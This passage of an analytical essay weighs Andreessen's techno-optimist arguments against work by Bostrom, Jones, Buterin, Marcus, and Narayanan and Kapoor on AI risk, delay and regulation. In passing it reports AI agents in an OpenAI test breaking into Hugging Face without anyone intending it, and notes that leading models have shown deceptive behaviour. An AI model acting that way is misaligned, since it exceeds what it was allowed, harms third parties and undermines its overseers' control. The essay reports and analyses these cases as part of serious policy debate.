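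Discrimination by software was already illegal in 2023. The law offers much less protection now, even though Congress has not changed the statute. Andreessen should worry about this more than most people, because he proposes enforcing existing law instead of writing new rules. But his essay reduces algorithmic bias to a kind of hate speech and doesn't mention discrimination among the crimes he says existing law will handle.

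### AI for defence

Andreessen's second remedy is to use AI for defence. He argues that the abilities that make AI dangerous also make it useful to defenders, and suggests using it in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. To counter fake people and videos, he proposes cryptographic signatures that let people prove who they are and that a recording is genuine.

Signatures can help a bank check that a caller is its customer, or help a newspaper show that its photograph is authentic. They would do nothing for the victims of fake intimate images. A teenager whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her is harmed even if they know it is fake, so labelling it as fake wouldn't console her.

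In computer security, the case for defence is much stronger, because a flaw has to be found before it can be either exploited or fixed. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release. Anthropic also tested whether the model could turn such flaws into working attacks. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, so at that time AI was more helpful to defenders than to attackers.

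The advantage lasted about a month. In April Anthropic repeated the test with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working attacks 181 times. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software, so they could find their own flaws first. It said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found so far were still unpatched. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

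These head starts are a sensible use of defensive AI, but they depend on companies withholding their strongest models from the public. Andreessen writes that AI "is like air" and will be everywhere. If he is right, defenders have only the months before someone publishes an equally capable model. He could correctly answer that no law required the companies to withhold their models, but they could also legally stop doing so.

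Fixes also have to be installed. A large company can fix a flaw within hours of learning about it, while the owner of a small website may never hear of it. Better tools for finding flaws don't protect a site that nobody maintains. In October 2026 a leak made public a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, a day before the fix would be available. The AI blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, called it probably the worst day in cybersecurity history so far, and expected that many little-visited sites would never recover. The leak would have been dangerous even without AI, but an attacker whose software can turn a published flaw into a working attack needs only that one day.

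Companies that run AI models can sometimes catch attackers who use them. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had detected and stopped a group that was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Wright's newsletter cited a criticism by Toby Murray, a professor of cybersecurity, that the company's account lacked the detail of a good incident report. Wright added that Anthropic had an interest in stressing the Chinese threat. If the account is broadly right, Andreessen overlooked this defence. It works only while attackers use somebody else's computers, since nobody is watching when they run an open model on their own.

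Defence is harder in biology than in software. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed them. The researchers worked with the suppliers on a fix before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97 per cent of the most worrying designs. Defence kept pace in this case, at least for orders placed with companies that screen. But vaccines take much longer to deploy than software patches, which can reach millions of machines overnight. A vaccine must be tested, manufactured and given to people, so an outbreak would have months to spread even if AI designed the vaccine in a day.

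Andreessen's remedies also assume that a person with bad intentions is behind each attack, someone the police can arrest or a defender can anticipate. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test that OpenAI had set them, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. Hacking was already illegal, but that did not deter the agents.

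## The claim that slowing AI kills people, and the list of enemies

In the June essay, Andreessen mostly argues that the dangers people see in AI are unreal or that existing laws can deal with them. In the October manifesto he goes further, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths a prevented AI could have averted are "a form of murder". Later he lists the ideas he blames, including both AI safety and AI ethics.

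### From growth to murder

Andreessen starts from the belief that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that only technology can keep growth going forever, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. In his account, markets steer the technology. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect it, while prices reflect it without anyone's help. Technology and markets together form a self-reinforcing engine that runs on energy and intelligence. AI adds intelligence, which solves problems, including deadly ones such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so he concludes that slowing AI leads to more deaths.

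Much of this is right. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before they were five, and fewer than one in twenty-five do now. Growth and new technology are a large part of the reason. Andreessen is also right that delay can kill without anyone noticing. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, newspapers find the victims, but nobody identifies the people who died while it was checking a good one.

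The step about markets is weaker. A price reflects what the buyer and the seller gain and lose, but not harm to everyone else. William Nordhaus, whom Andreessen cites on the value inventors create, won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change. He has long argued for a carbon tax because polluters don't pay for the damage they do. Similarly, if an AI company's model helps a stranger make a virus, most of the loss would fall on people who never bought anything from the company. So even if growth is good in general, a market can build a particular technology too fast.

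"Murder" normally means killing somebody on purpose, and people who want to slow AI are trying to prevent deaths. The kindest reading of Andreessen's claim is that blocking a rescue is worse than failing to attempt one. He needs some distinction like this, because an investor who funds chatbot characters instead of drug research also fails to prevent avoidable deaths. If a harbour master stops a lifeboat from leaving, most people will blame him for the drownings more than they blame those who stayed at home, but few would blame him if he had good reason to think the boat would sink.

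If stopping a good technology is murder, then so is rushing out a bad one. The manifesto gives vaccines as the answer to pandemics, but in 1955 Cutter Laboratories, an American manufacturer, shipped polio vaccine that contained live virus. It killed ten people and paralysed many more. The government briefly suspended the whole vaccination programme and demanded stricter tests. Calling such deaths murder doesn't help an official decide how much testing is enough. Andreessen says he follows the economist Thomas Sowell's "Constrained Vision", which expects trade-offs and no perfect solutions. Someone who holds that view should ask how many people a delay would kill and how many it would save.

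### How much safety a delay must buy

Suppose that AI, once it arrives, will save L lives a year, and that a delay puts this off by d years. The delay costs L × d lives. Suppose it also gives researchers time to lower the chance of human extinction by some amount, Δp. If N people are alive, extinction would kill all N, so the reduction saves Δp × N lives on average. Counting only living people, the delay breaks even when

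Δp = L × d / N

To break even in a world of 8 billion people, a one-year delay in AI must lower the chance of extinction enough to save, on average, as many lives as AI would have saved that year. If AI would save 1 million lives a year, slightly fewer than are lost on the world's roads, the chance must fall by 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. If AI would save 60 million a year, roughly everyone who now dies, it must fall by 0.75 points, or one in 133.

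Whether a year of safety work could achieve that depends mostly on how large the risk is to begin with. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. At that estimate, the year's work would have to remove 0.25 per cent of the risk in the first case, which seems easy, and 15 per cent of it in the second, which seems hard. A sceptic who puts the whole risk at one in 10,000 should reject the delay even in the first case, because a year's work can't remove more risk than there is.

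Andreessen puts the risk of extinction at zero because he thinks it is a category error to credit a machine with the will to kill. If he were right, no delay could save lives by reducing that risk. The claim that slowing AI is murder therefore adds little to the June essay. It persuades only people who already think the risk is tiny, and they would have opposed a delay anyway.

### What the sum leaves out

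The sum includes only the lives that a delay would save by preventing extinction, but better safeguards might also prevent smaller disasters. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a year's delay made an AI-assisted pandemic of that size one percentage point less likely, it would save 150,000 lives on average, or 15 per cent of the lives lost to the delay in the first example.

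The claim also assumes that all AI work slows equally. The pause letter applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, or brake a car before it hits somebody, could have kept improving. In his reply to the manifesto, Meyer asked who wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. This objection has become weaker as general models have become useful in research, because halting the largest ones would now slow some medical work too. But not every preventable death is caused by a shortage of intelligence. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, although bed nets and effective drugs already exist.

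Every life counts the same in this calculation, however long it would have lasted. Most of the 60 million people who die each year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure for the second example would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19. Andreessen's side can answer that AI might add far more than ten years. Bostrom has worked out that answer in detail, and he also wrote the best-known reply to the remaining assumption, that future people do not count.

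### People who do not exist yet

Twenty years before the manifesto, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made a far more extreme case for hurrying than Andreessen's. The group of galaxies that includes our own has about ten trillion stars, and he supposed that each could support ten billion people. On that assumption, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

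He then explained why this is not a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could delay technology by only years or decades. Losing one year out of a billion loses a billionth of the future, but raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point reduces the future's expected value by a hundredth. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

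Andreessen can't easily set this aside, because he also wants many more people to exist in the future. He writes that technology's "ultimate mission" is "to advance life both on Earth and in the stars", and hopes for a population of 50 billion. If extinction would also prevent those 50 billion lives, N is 58 billion, and the break-even figure for the 60-million case drops to about 0.1 points. He could reply, as many philosophers would, that people who may never exist have no claim on the living, but then he should not offer them as a reason for building faster.

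Bostrom considered that reply in 2003. He wrote that someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them, so speed matters a good deal more on that view.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out that balance and gives a much better version of Andreessen's argument than the manifesto does, though Andreessen had dismissed an earlier book of his as thought experiments. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He says people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette forget these deaths, and that a better comparison is risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

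His first model, a very simple one, assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends on the 1,400-year figure, so if AI added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

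That model compares launching now with never launching, whereas Andreessen objects to delay. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the risk each year. If that share is a tenth, his formula makes it best to launch once the risk is below about 19 per cent. The best wait is about eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent, and a little over nine years from 50 per cent. So even on a calculation that ignores future generations, slowing down sometimes saves lives, contrary to Andreessen's claim that any slowdown costs them.

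Bostrom's numbers also overstate how many people would die during a short wait. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With that lower rate in the formula, the risk level at which to launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. But the lower rate understates deaths over a long delay, since today's population would die faster as it grew older.

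In a later model, Bostrom supposes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to examine. On that assumption, he favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing before its full release, often for months or a few years. He doubts that systems just short of that level would cut death rates soon, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most people. This counts against Andreessen's claim that any deceleration costs lives, at least in the near term.

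Other parts of the paper support Andreessen's case. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, while comfortable young people have less to lose by waiting. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into the military, and a government might build a system of control that outlives its purpose. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities might jump suddenly and more dangerously when it ended.

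He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the argument more bluntly in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, writing that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that he had also planned to analyse the question in terms of minimising existential risk, but left that for later. Commenters then argued over whether a society should decide anything this way. One thought it obvious that it should not, and the reply was that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia, or even to living foreigners.

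### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones makes a similar calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody, and asks how long people should use it. His rule is to continue until the value of a year of life, divided by annual consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten. In the United States people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is now roughly six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

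The answer depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, in a way economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they will be 57 per cent richer and will have taken a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start.

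Jones says he made up the risk figures, so they are not estimates, but they show that economic growth alone can justify very little extinction risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, when extra consumption brings sharply diminishing returns, hardly any such risk is worth taking, however much AI speeds up the economy.

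Saving lives justifies more risk than economic growth does. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate, and the one-off chance of extinction that people should accept rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. The increase is so large because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Andreessen builds his case on growth and brings in the lives at the end, but his sentence about preventable deaths is a better argument than his pages on abundance.

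Jones also found that giving more weight to the future can strengthen the case for AI, which seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper. But Jones's society chooses between using AI and never using it, so refusing it shortens the lives of every later generation, whereas a delay shortens only the lives of people who die in the meantime. His models leave out safety research, and he says that it may be best to wait until that research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added pauses to the model. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best choice.

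### Twelve names for one enemy

After the parts on growth and strength comes "The Enemy". Andreessen claims that for six decades a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked "against technology and against life", and he gives twelve names under which it operates:

| Name in the manifesto | What people usually mean by it | Early source |
|---|---|---|
| "existential risk" | Dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future | Bostrom's 2002 paper on the subject |
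| "sustainability" | Meeting present needs without leaving later generations worse off | Forestry, then a 1987 UN report |
| "ESG" | Judging investments partly by a company's environmental, social and governance record | A 2004 report by the UN and banks |
| "Sustainable Development Goals" | Seventeen aims for 2030, starting with an end to poverty | UN member states, 2015 |
| "social responsibility" | Duties of companies beyond making a profit | American business writers of the 1950s |
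| "stakeholder capitalism" | Running firms for workers, customers and neighbours as well as shareholders | Management theory of the 1970s and 1980s |
| "Precautionary Principle" | Lack of proof of harm is no reason to postpone protection against a serious danger | West German environmental policy of the 1970s |
| "trust and safety" | Limiting abuse, fraud and harmful content online | Online marketplaces, around 1999 |
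| "tech ethics" | Asking whom a technology harms and who should answer for it | Universities, then technology companies |
| "risk management" | Working out what could go wrong and limiting the loss | Insurance, in the 1950s |
| "de-growth" | Deliberately shrinking production in rich countries | French ecological writers of the 1970s |
| "the limits of growth" | The claim that a finite planet will bring growth to an end | *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book |

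Andreessen says that many of the ideas behind these names derive from Communism. But risk management is standard practice in insurance and banking, and his own firm does a version of it by spreading its money over many start-ups because it expects most of them to fail. Only the last two names stand for opposition to growth. The Sustainable Development Goals include a target of at least 7 per cent annual growth in the poorest countries. Bostrom, who did more than anyone to make existential risk a subject of study, began his 2003 paper by lamenting the lives lost to slow technological development.

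In Andreessen's account, each of the twelve ideas gives somebody a reason to tell a builder to wait, or to consider something besides what customers will pay for. If everything good comes from growth, such a reason looks like an attack on everything good. This explains why he sees no need to distinguish people who fear extinction from people who test hiring software or invest pension funds. To distinguish them, he would have to ask which restraints have prevented harm and which have only wasted time, and he never does so in the manifesto.

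Further down, Andreessen's list of enemies includes "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" and "speech control". His opponents also dislike several of these things. People in AI ethics object to concentrated corporate power, and some people who fear catastrophe worry about a single company or state controlling the strongest systems.

Before any of this, he writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He deserves some credit for this, because he names no living opponent in this part and invites the people he disagrees with to join him, whereas in June he had called them "paid to be doomers". But only people can commit murder, so that charge has to be against people. "Trust and safety" and "tech ethics" are also the jobs of thousands of people, and he calls the ivory tower "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable", words that describe people.

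He then says that people hold the bad ideas because they suffer from "ressentiment", Friedrich Nietzsche's term for the bitterness that the weak feel towards the strong, and that they need help to escape from a "labyrinth of pain". This sounds gentler than June's accusation of greed, but it treats disagreement as an illness and is just as irrelevant to whether a researcher's findings are true. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, complained that Andreessen declares anyone who disagrees to be immoral and an enemy. His complaint overlooks the disclaimer but describes the rest of the part well enough.

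### Precaution and nuclear power

The precautionary principle is the only one of the twelve that Andreessen argues against at any length. He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, and that it is "deeply immoral". He tells readers that they "must jettison it with extreme prejudice".

Nuclear power is his best example of caution that kills. Coal smoke causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, even counting Chernobyl. Germany closed reactors because voters and politicians feared nuclear power, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced the reactors.

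His history is less reliable. West German officials developed the principle in the early 1970s mostly to deal with air pollution, and people who apply it consistently should worry about coal at least as much as about reactors. The country's 1959 nuclear law already required operators to take precautions, but one of its stated aims was to promote nuclear energy. In the United States, utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors from the mid-1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and building costs soared. Stricter safety rules helped raise those costs, but American regulators weren't applying the precautionary principle.

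The precautionary principle would have forbidden fire only in its strong version, which says that nobody may do anything until they have proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein showed in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids everything, including precautions, since doing nothing also carries risks. Andreessen's attack succeeds against it. The version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It would have allowed fire but required precautions such as chimneys. Adam Smith, another of the manifesto's patron saints, admitted in *The Wealth of Nations* that a law forcing builders to put up party walls, which stop fire from spreading between houses, infringes natural liberty, but he supported it anyway.

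Precaution makes most sense where a mistake is permanent, and the nuclear example also differs from extinction because society can still correct the policy. Andreessen writes that America can build the thousand reactors President Nixon wanted in 1973 "anytime we decide we want to". Building them now would not bring back the people who died of coal smoke in the meantime, but after extinction no one would be left to correct the mistake.

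He also relies on precaution. In June he asked the people who fear AI for a testable hypothesis. In October he asked his readers to act for the sake of people who would have been saved by an AI that doesn't exist, and nobody can observe how many there are. Acting on a careful estimate of such lives is reasonable, but the people who want to guard against an AI catastrophe are doing the same thing, so he can't demand proof only from them.

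### The patron saints

Among the manifesto's sources, critics noticed Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and Nick Land first. Andreessen says the line he adapts from Marinetti comes from "a manifesto of a different time and place". That was the Futurist manifesto, from Italy in 1909, which also glorifies war as the world's only hygiene. Ten years later Marinetti helped write the founding programme of Italian Fascism. Quoting him doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, and Andreessen's own manifesto praises liberal democracy and free speech. But the sentence he borrowed is about violence and struggle, and he put it in a part that calls technologists "conquerors". From Land he takes the "techno-capital machine", in which markets and technology feed each other's growth. Land saw capitalism as a process that uses human beings and will leave them behind, and wrote in the 1990s that "Nothing human makes it out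 of the near-future". Andreessen instead says the machine is pro-human and "works for us", without saying what Land got wrong. Land is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on whether people will stay in control, but unlike Yudkowsky he doesn't mind if they lose it.

Two of Andreessen's other patron saints are hard to reconcile with his list of enemies. Bertrand Russell drafted the 1955 statement, signed by Albert Einstein and others, that asked whether humanity would renounce war or destroy itself with nuclear weapons. John von Neumann published the essay "Can We Survive Technology?" the same year. Both warned that a new invention might destroy civilisation, much as Hinton did in 2023, though neither was demoralised about science.

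### How readers took it

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported the manifesto's line about murder. It also noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and that Andreessen was due at Schumer's forum on AI on 24 October, eight days after the manifesto came out. The line was therefore part of an argument with the people who might write the rules for AI, as well as an apparent provocation to other technologists.

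Much of the press treated the manifesto as a performance. Fortune (2023) found its style more notable than its substance and compared it to Milton on acid in a Napa vineyard. VentureBeat read it as a sharp rebuke to people who worry about the effects of rapid technological change. 404 Media, a technology news site, said that Andreessen was fighting a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. That is a fair reply to the manifesto's opening, where unnamed people say that technology is always about to ruin everything, but less fair to the part on nuclear power, whose opponents were real and won. Meyer saw an attack on institutions and on risk management itself, and asked about the lives that AI could end, which the murder claim leaves out.

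Sympathetic readers liked the manifesto's mood as much as its arguments. James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who had just published *The Conservative Futurist*, interviewed Andreessen for his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, and said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. Andreessen's firm has since softened how it presents the manifesto. Its 2026 summary of the podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen discuss the text describes a conversation about how technology can "support marginalized communities" and doesn't mention enemies.

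The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with a couple of disagreements, and welcomed it as the kind of enthusiasm that could end the gloom of the 2010s. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, on his blog Noahpinion, he explained the idea in his own words because Andreessen's version did not quite match his.

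## Optimists who accept one or both sets of concerns

Other optimists were less willing than Pethokoukis or Smith to accept the whole manifesto. They shared Andreessen's belief that technology has made life enormously better, but they didn't think this settled whether AI might cause a catastrophe, or whether companies should answer for biased software. They were right, because technology can improve life on average over a century while one product harms the people whose applications it screens. Someone can also be certain that AI will never wipe out humanity and still want to know why a model gives Black men's CVs lower scores.

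Andreessen rejects both the fear of catastrophe and the concern about present harms, while Marcus, in his reply to the October manifesto, accepts both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt the catastrophe but worry about present harms in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes catastrophe very seriously in *My techno-optimism* (2023), but for most other harms he would rather build defences than write rules. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, shows the same combination more clearly. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he has praised the restraint of a California bill on catastrophic risks and argued against state bills on discrimination by algorithms.

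| | Present harms need dedicated rules and staff | Present harms don't need them |
|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe is a serious policy concern** | Gary Marcus, in Marcus's reply to the October manifesto | Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional; Vitalik Buterin, with reservations, in *My techno-optimism* |
| **AI catastrophe is impossible, or too speculative to drive policy** | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* | Marc Andreessen, in the June essay and the October manifesto |

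### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin published his essay on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto. Much of the beginning is close to Andreessen's own views. Buterin shows a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the world wars and the Spanish flu are only dips in a steep climb. He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, and says he makes any exception to his enthusiasm with a heavy heart.

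Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how people have solved the problems that technology causes. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research. Buterin credits deliberate action rather than the "techno-capital machine", a phrase Andreessen took from Land. He thinks companies that maximise profit will build too much of some things and too little of others.

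Buterin would be most careful with AI, because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake people's. He fears extinction for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave, that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody to interfere. But he also fears some futures in which people survive. They might live comfortably while machines make every important decision, as in Iain Banks's Culture novels, and Buterin thinks this would make them pets. Or a small elite might use AI to watch everybody and robots to fight its wars, with no soldiers left who could refuse an order. A reader who agrees with Andreessen that machines have no will of their own can dismiss the fear of extinction more easily than the fear of such an elite, which requires only a person who wants power. Andreessen has much the same fear about the Chinese Communist Party.

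Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and that don't depend on a central authority. His examples include air filters, cheap tests for viruses, vaccines made from published instructions, secure chips in phones, and cryptography that lets someone prove they are a citizen without revealing which one. He would hold back superintelligent AI that acts independently of people. He prefers tools that a person steers at each step, leading eventually to brain implants. He is wary of e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons because he says it relies on the most powerful country reliably being one of the good guys.

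Buterin also prefers tools to rules on misinformation. He admires Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm selects notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, which may not be the most popular ones. He thinks that as such tools improve, people will have less reason to fight over censorship. This is a better answer to who decides what is false than anything in the June essay. But Community Notes can't help a rejected job applicant, who has no post to correct. Buterin doesn't discuss hiring software, and his silence is weak evidence that he would oppose rules for it, so his place in the table is the least certain.

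Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, said in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's essay combines many ideas that people often think are in tension. When Buterin appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host said the essay had won praise from both people who wanted to speed up AI and those most worried about it.

His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), would be harder for accelerationists to like. People in AI safety had told him that good defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence could arrive in about six years. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his essay and asked what regulation he would support if they were right. He was lukewarm about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with opponents who claimed it threatened open-source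 developers, but he thought it was too closely tied to the technology of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just reported training an excellent model for about $6 million, though that figure excludes the cost of earlier research.

He preferred liability, so that victims could sue the people who use, run or build a harmful system. He also suggested making the owners of hijacked equipment liable if an AI uses it in a catastrophe, to give everyone a reason to secure their computers. The attack on Hugging Face makes this idea look harsh. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers to cause a catastrophe, Hugging Face would have had to help pay for the damage, even though it was the victim of the break-in.

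If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed a permission every week. The same signatures would serve every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. But any one of the three bodies could halt the industry by refusing to sign, which is a lot of power to give one body, given Buterin's distrust of central control. He calls both liability and the chip controls temporary, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

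### Marcus and the safety of aeroplanes

Marcus also calls himself a techno-optimist, and says he has founded two AI companies and worked on AI since childhood. He objects to what the manifesto omits, including Chernobyl, misinformation and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. He complains that Andreessen praises testing ideas empirically but cites no empirical studies. That is a little unfair, because Andreessen does mention Nordhaus's estimate of what inventors earn.

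Marcus's best example is aviation, where he credits airworthiness rules with keeping planes "unbelievably safe". The officials who write those rules aren't opposed to flying, and airlines would sell fewer tickets if passengers expected to crash. For Marcus, optimism about the long run means finding near-term and long-term risks and working on them. He had already signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing, where he asked for independent reviews of AI systems. That spring he had also argued that AI needn't be superintelligent to do great damage, since criminals could do plenty of harm with a mediocre system. Someone who thinks this has little reason to choose between the two camps. But his reply to Andreessen is short, and he doesn't say which rules he wants or what they would cost.

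*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) combines the two in a more personal way. Clark compares AI to a shape in a dark room that he thinks is a real creature, though some people want to believe it is a pile of clothes on a chair. He argues that people can tame the creature only if they admit it is there. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster makes the opposite point, and neither comparison is evidence. Clark also has a commercial interest in AI as a founder of Anthropic.

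### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Clark's description of AI as a creature. They call it a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be enormous but will come slowly, and they think people can stay in control of it. Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) presents their view as an answer to both boosters and doomers.

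They expect slow change because companies need time to turn new AI methods into products, and people need time to adapt to them. Electricity brought factories little extra productivity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings around it. Testing also takes time. A hospital program for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own trials but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. Andreessen, who now says that a messy world will disappoint utopians and doomers alike, could agree with most of this.

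Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is some evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly.

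Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster that its makers never intended, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true chance may be zero and that further research could show it. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Andreessen's doubt is very different, because he considers the fear a category error, which would leave nothing to research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, which they regard as an important engineering problem.

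They are calm about misalignment mainly because organisations usually trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in minor ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off. The July 2026 attack weakens this argument, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test and still reached a real company. But it supports their claim that the main defences belong outside the model, with the people it might harm, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

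The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has significant flaws, and suspects that it is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

Because they doubt the predicted catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to present and likely harms. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In the 2025 essay they rank entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power well above machine takeover. Like Andreessen, they say the danger comes from people, but he means criminals and hostile governments, whereas they include employers and AI companies.

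They propose resilience, which means acting in advance so that a society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their measures fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge, through research on risks, technical staff in government and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems;
- preparing for trouble, with early warning systems, a duty to report incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
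- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They think the first three groups are worth pursuing whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth would make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about AI, so they want governments to pursue that group cautiously and be ready to change course.

They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful AI and bans on open models. If everybody relies on a few models, a flaw in one of them affects everybody, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. So they agree with Andreessen in opposing the policy he attacked hardest in June 2023. They don't endorse everything AI ethicists ask for either. They warn that a law that labels all of hiring high-risk may put a program that reads scanned forms in the same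 category as one that rejects applicants.

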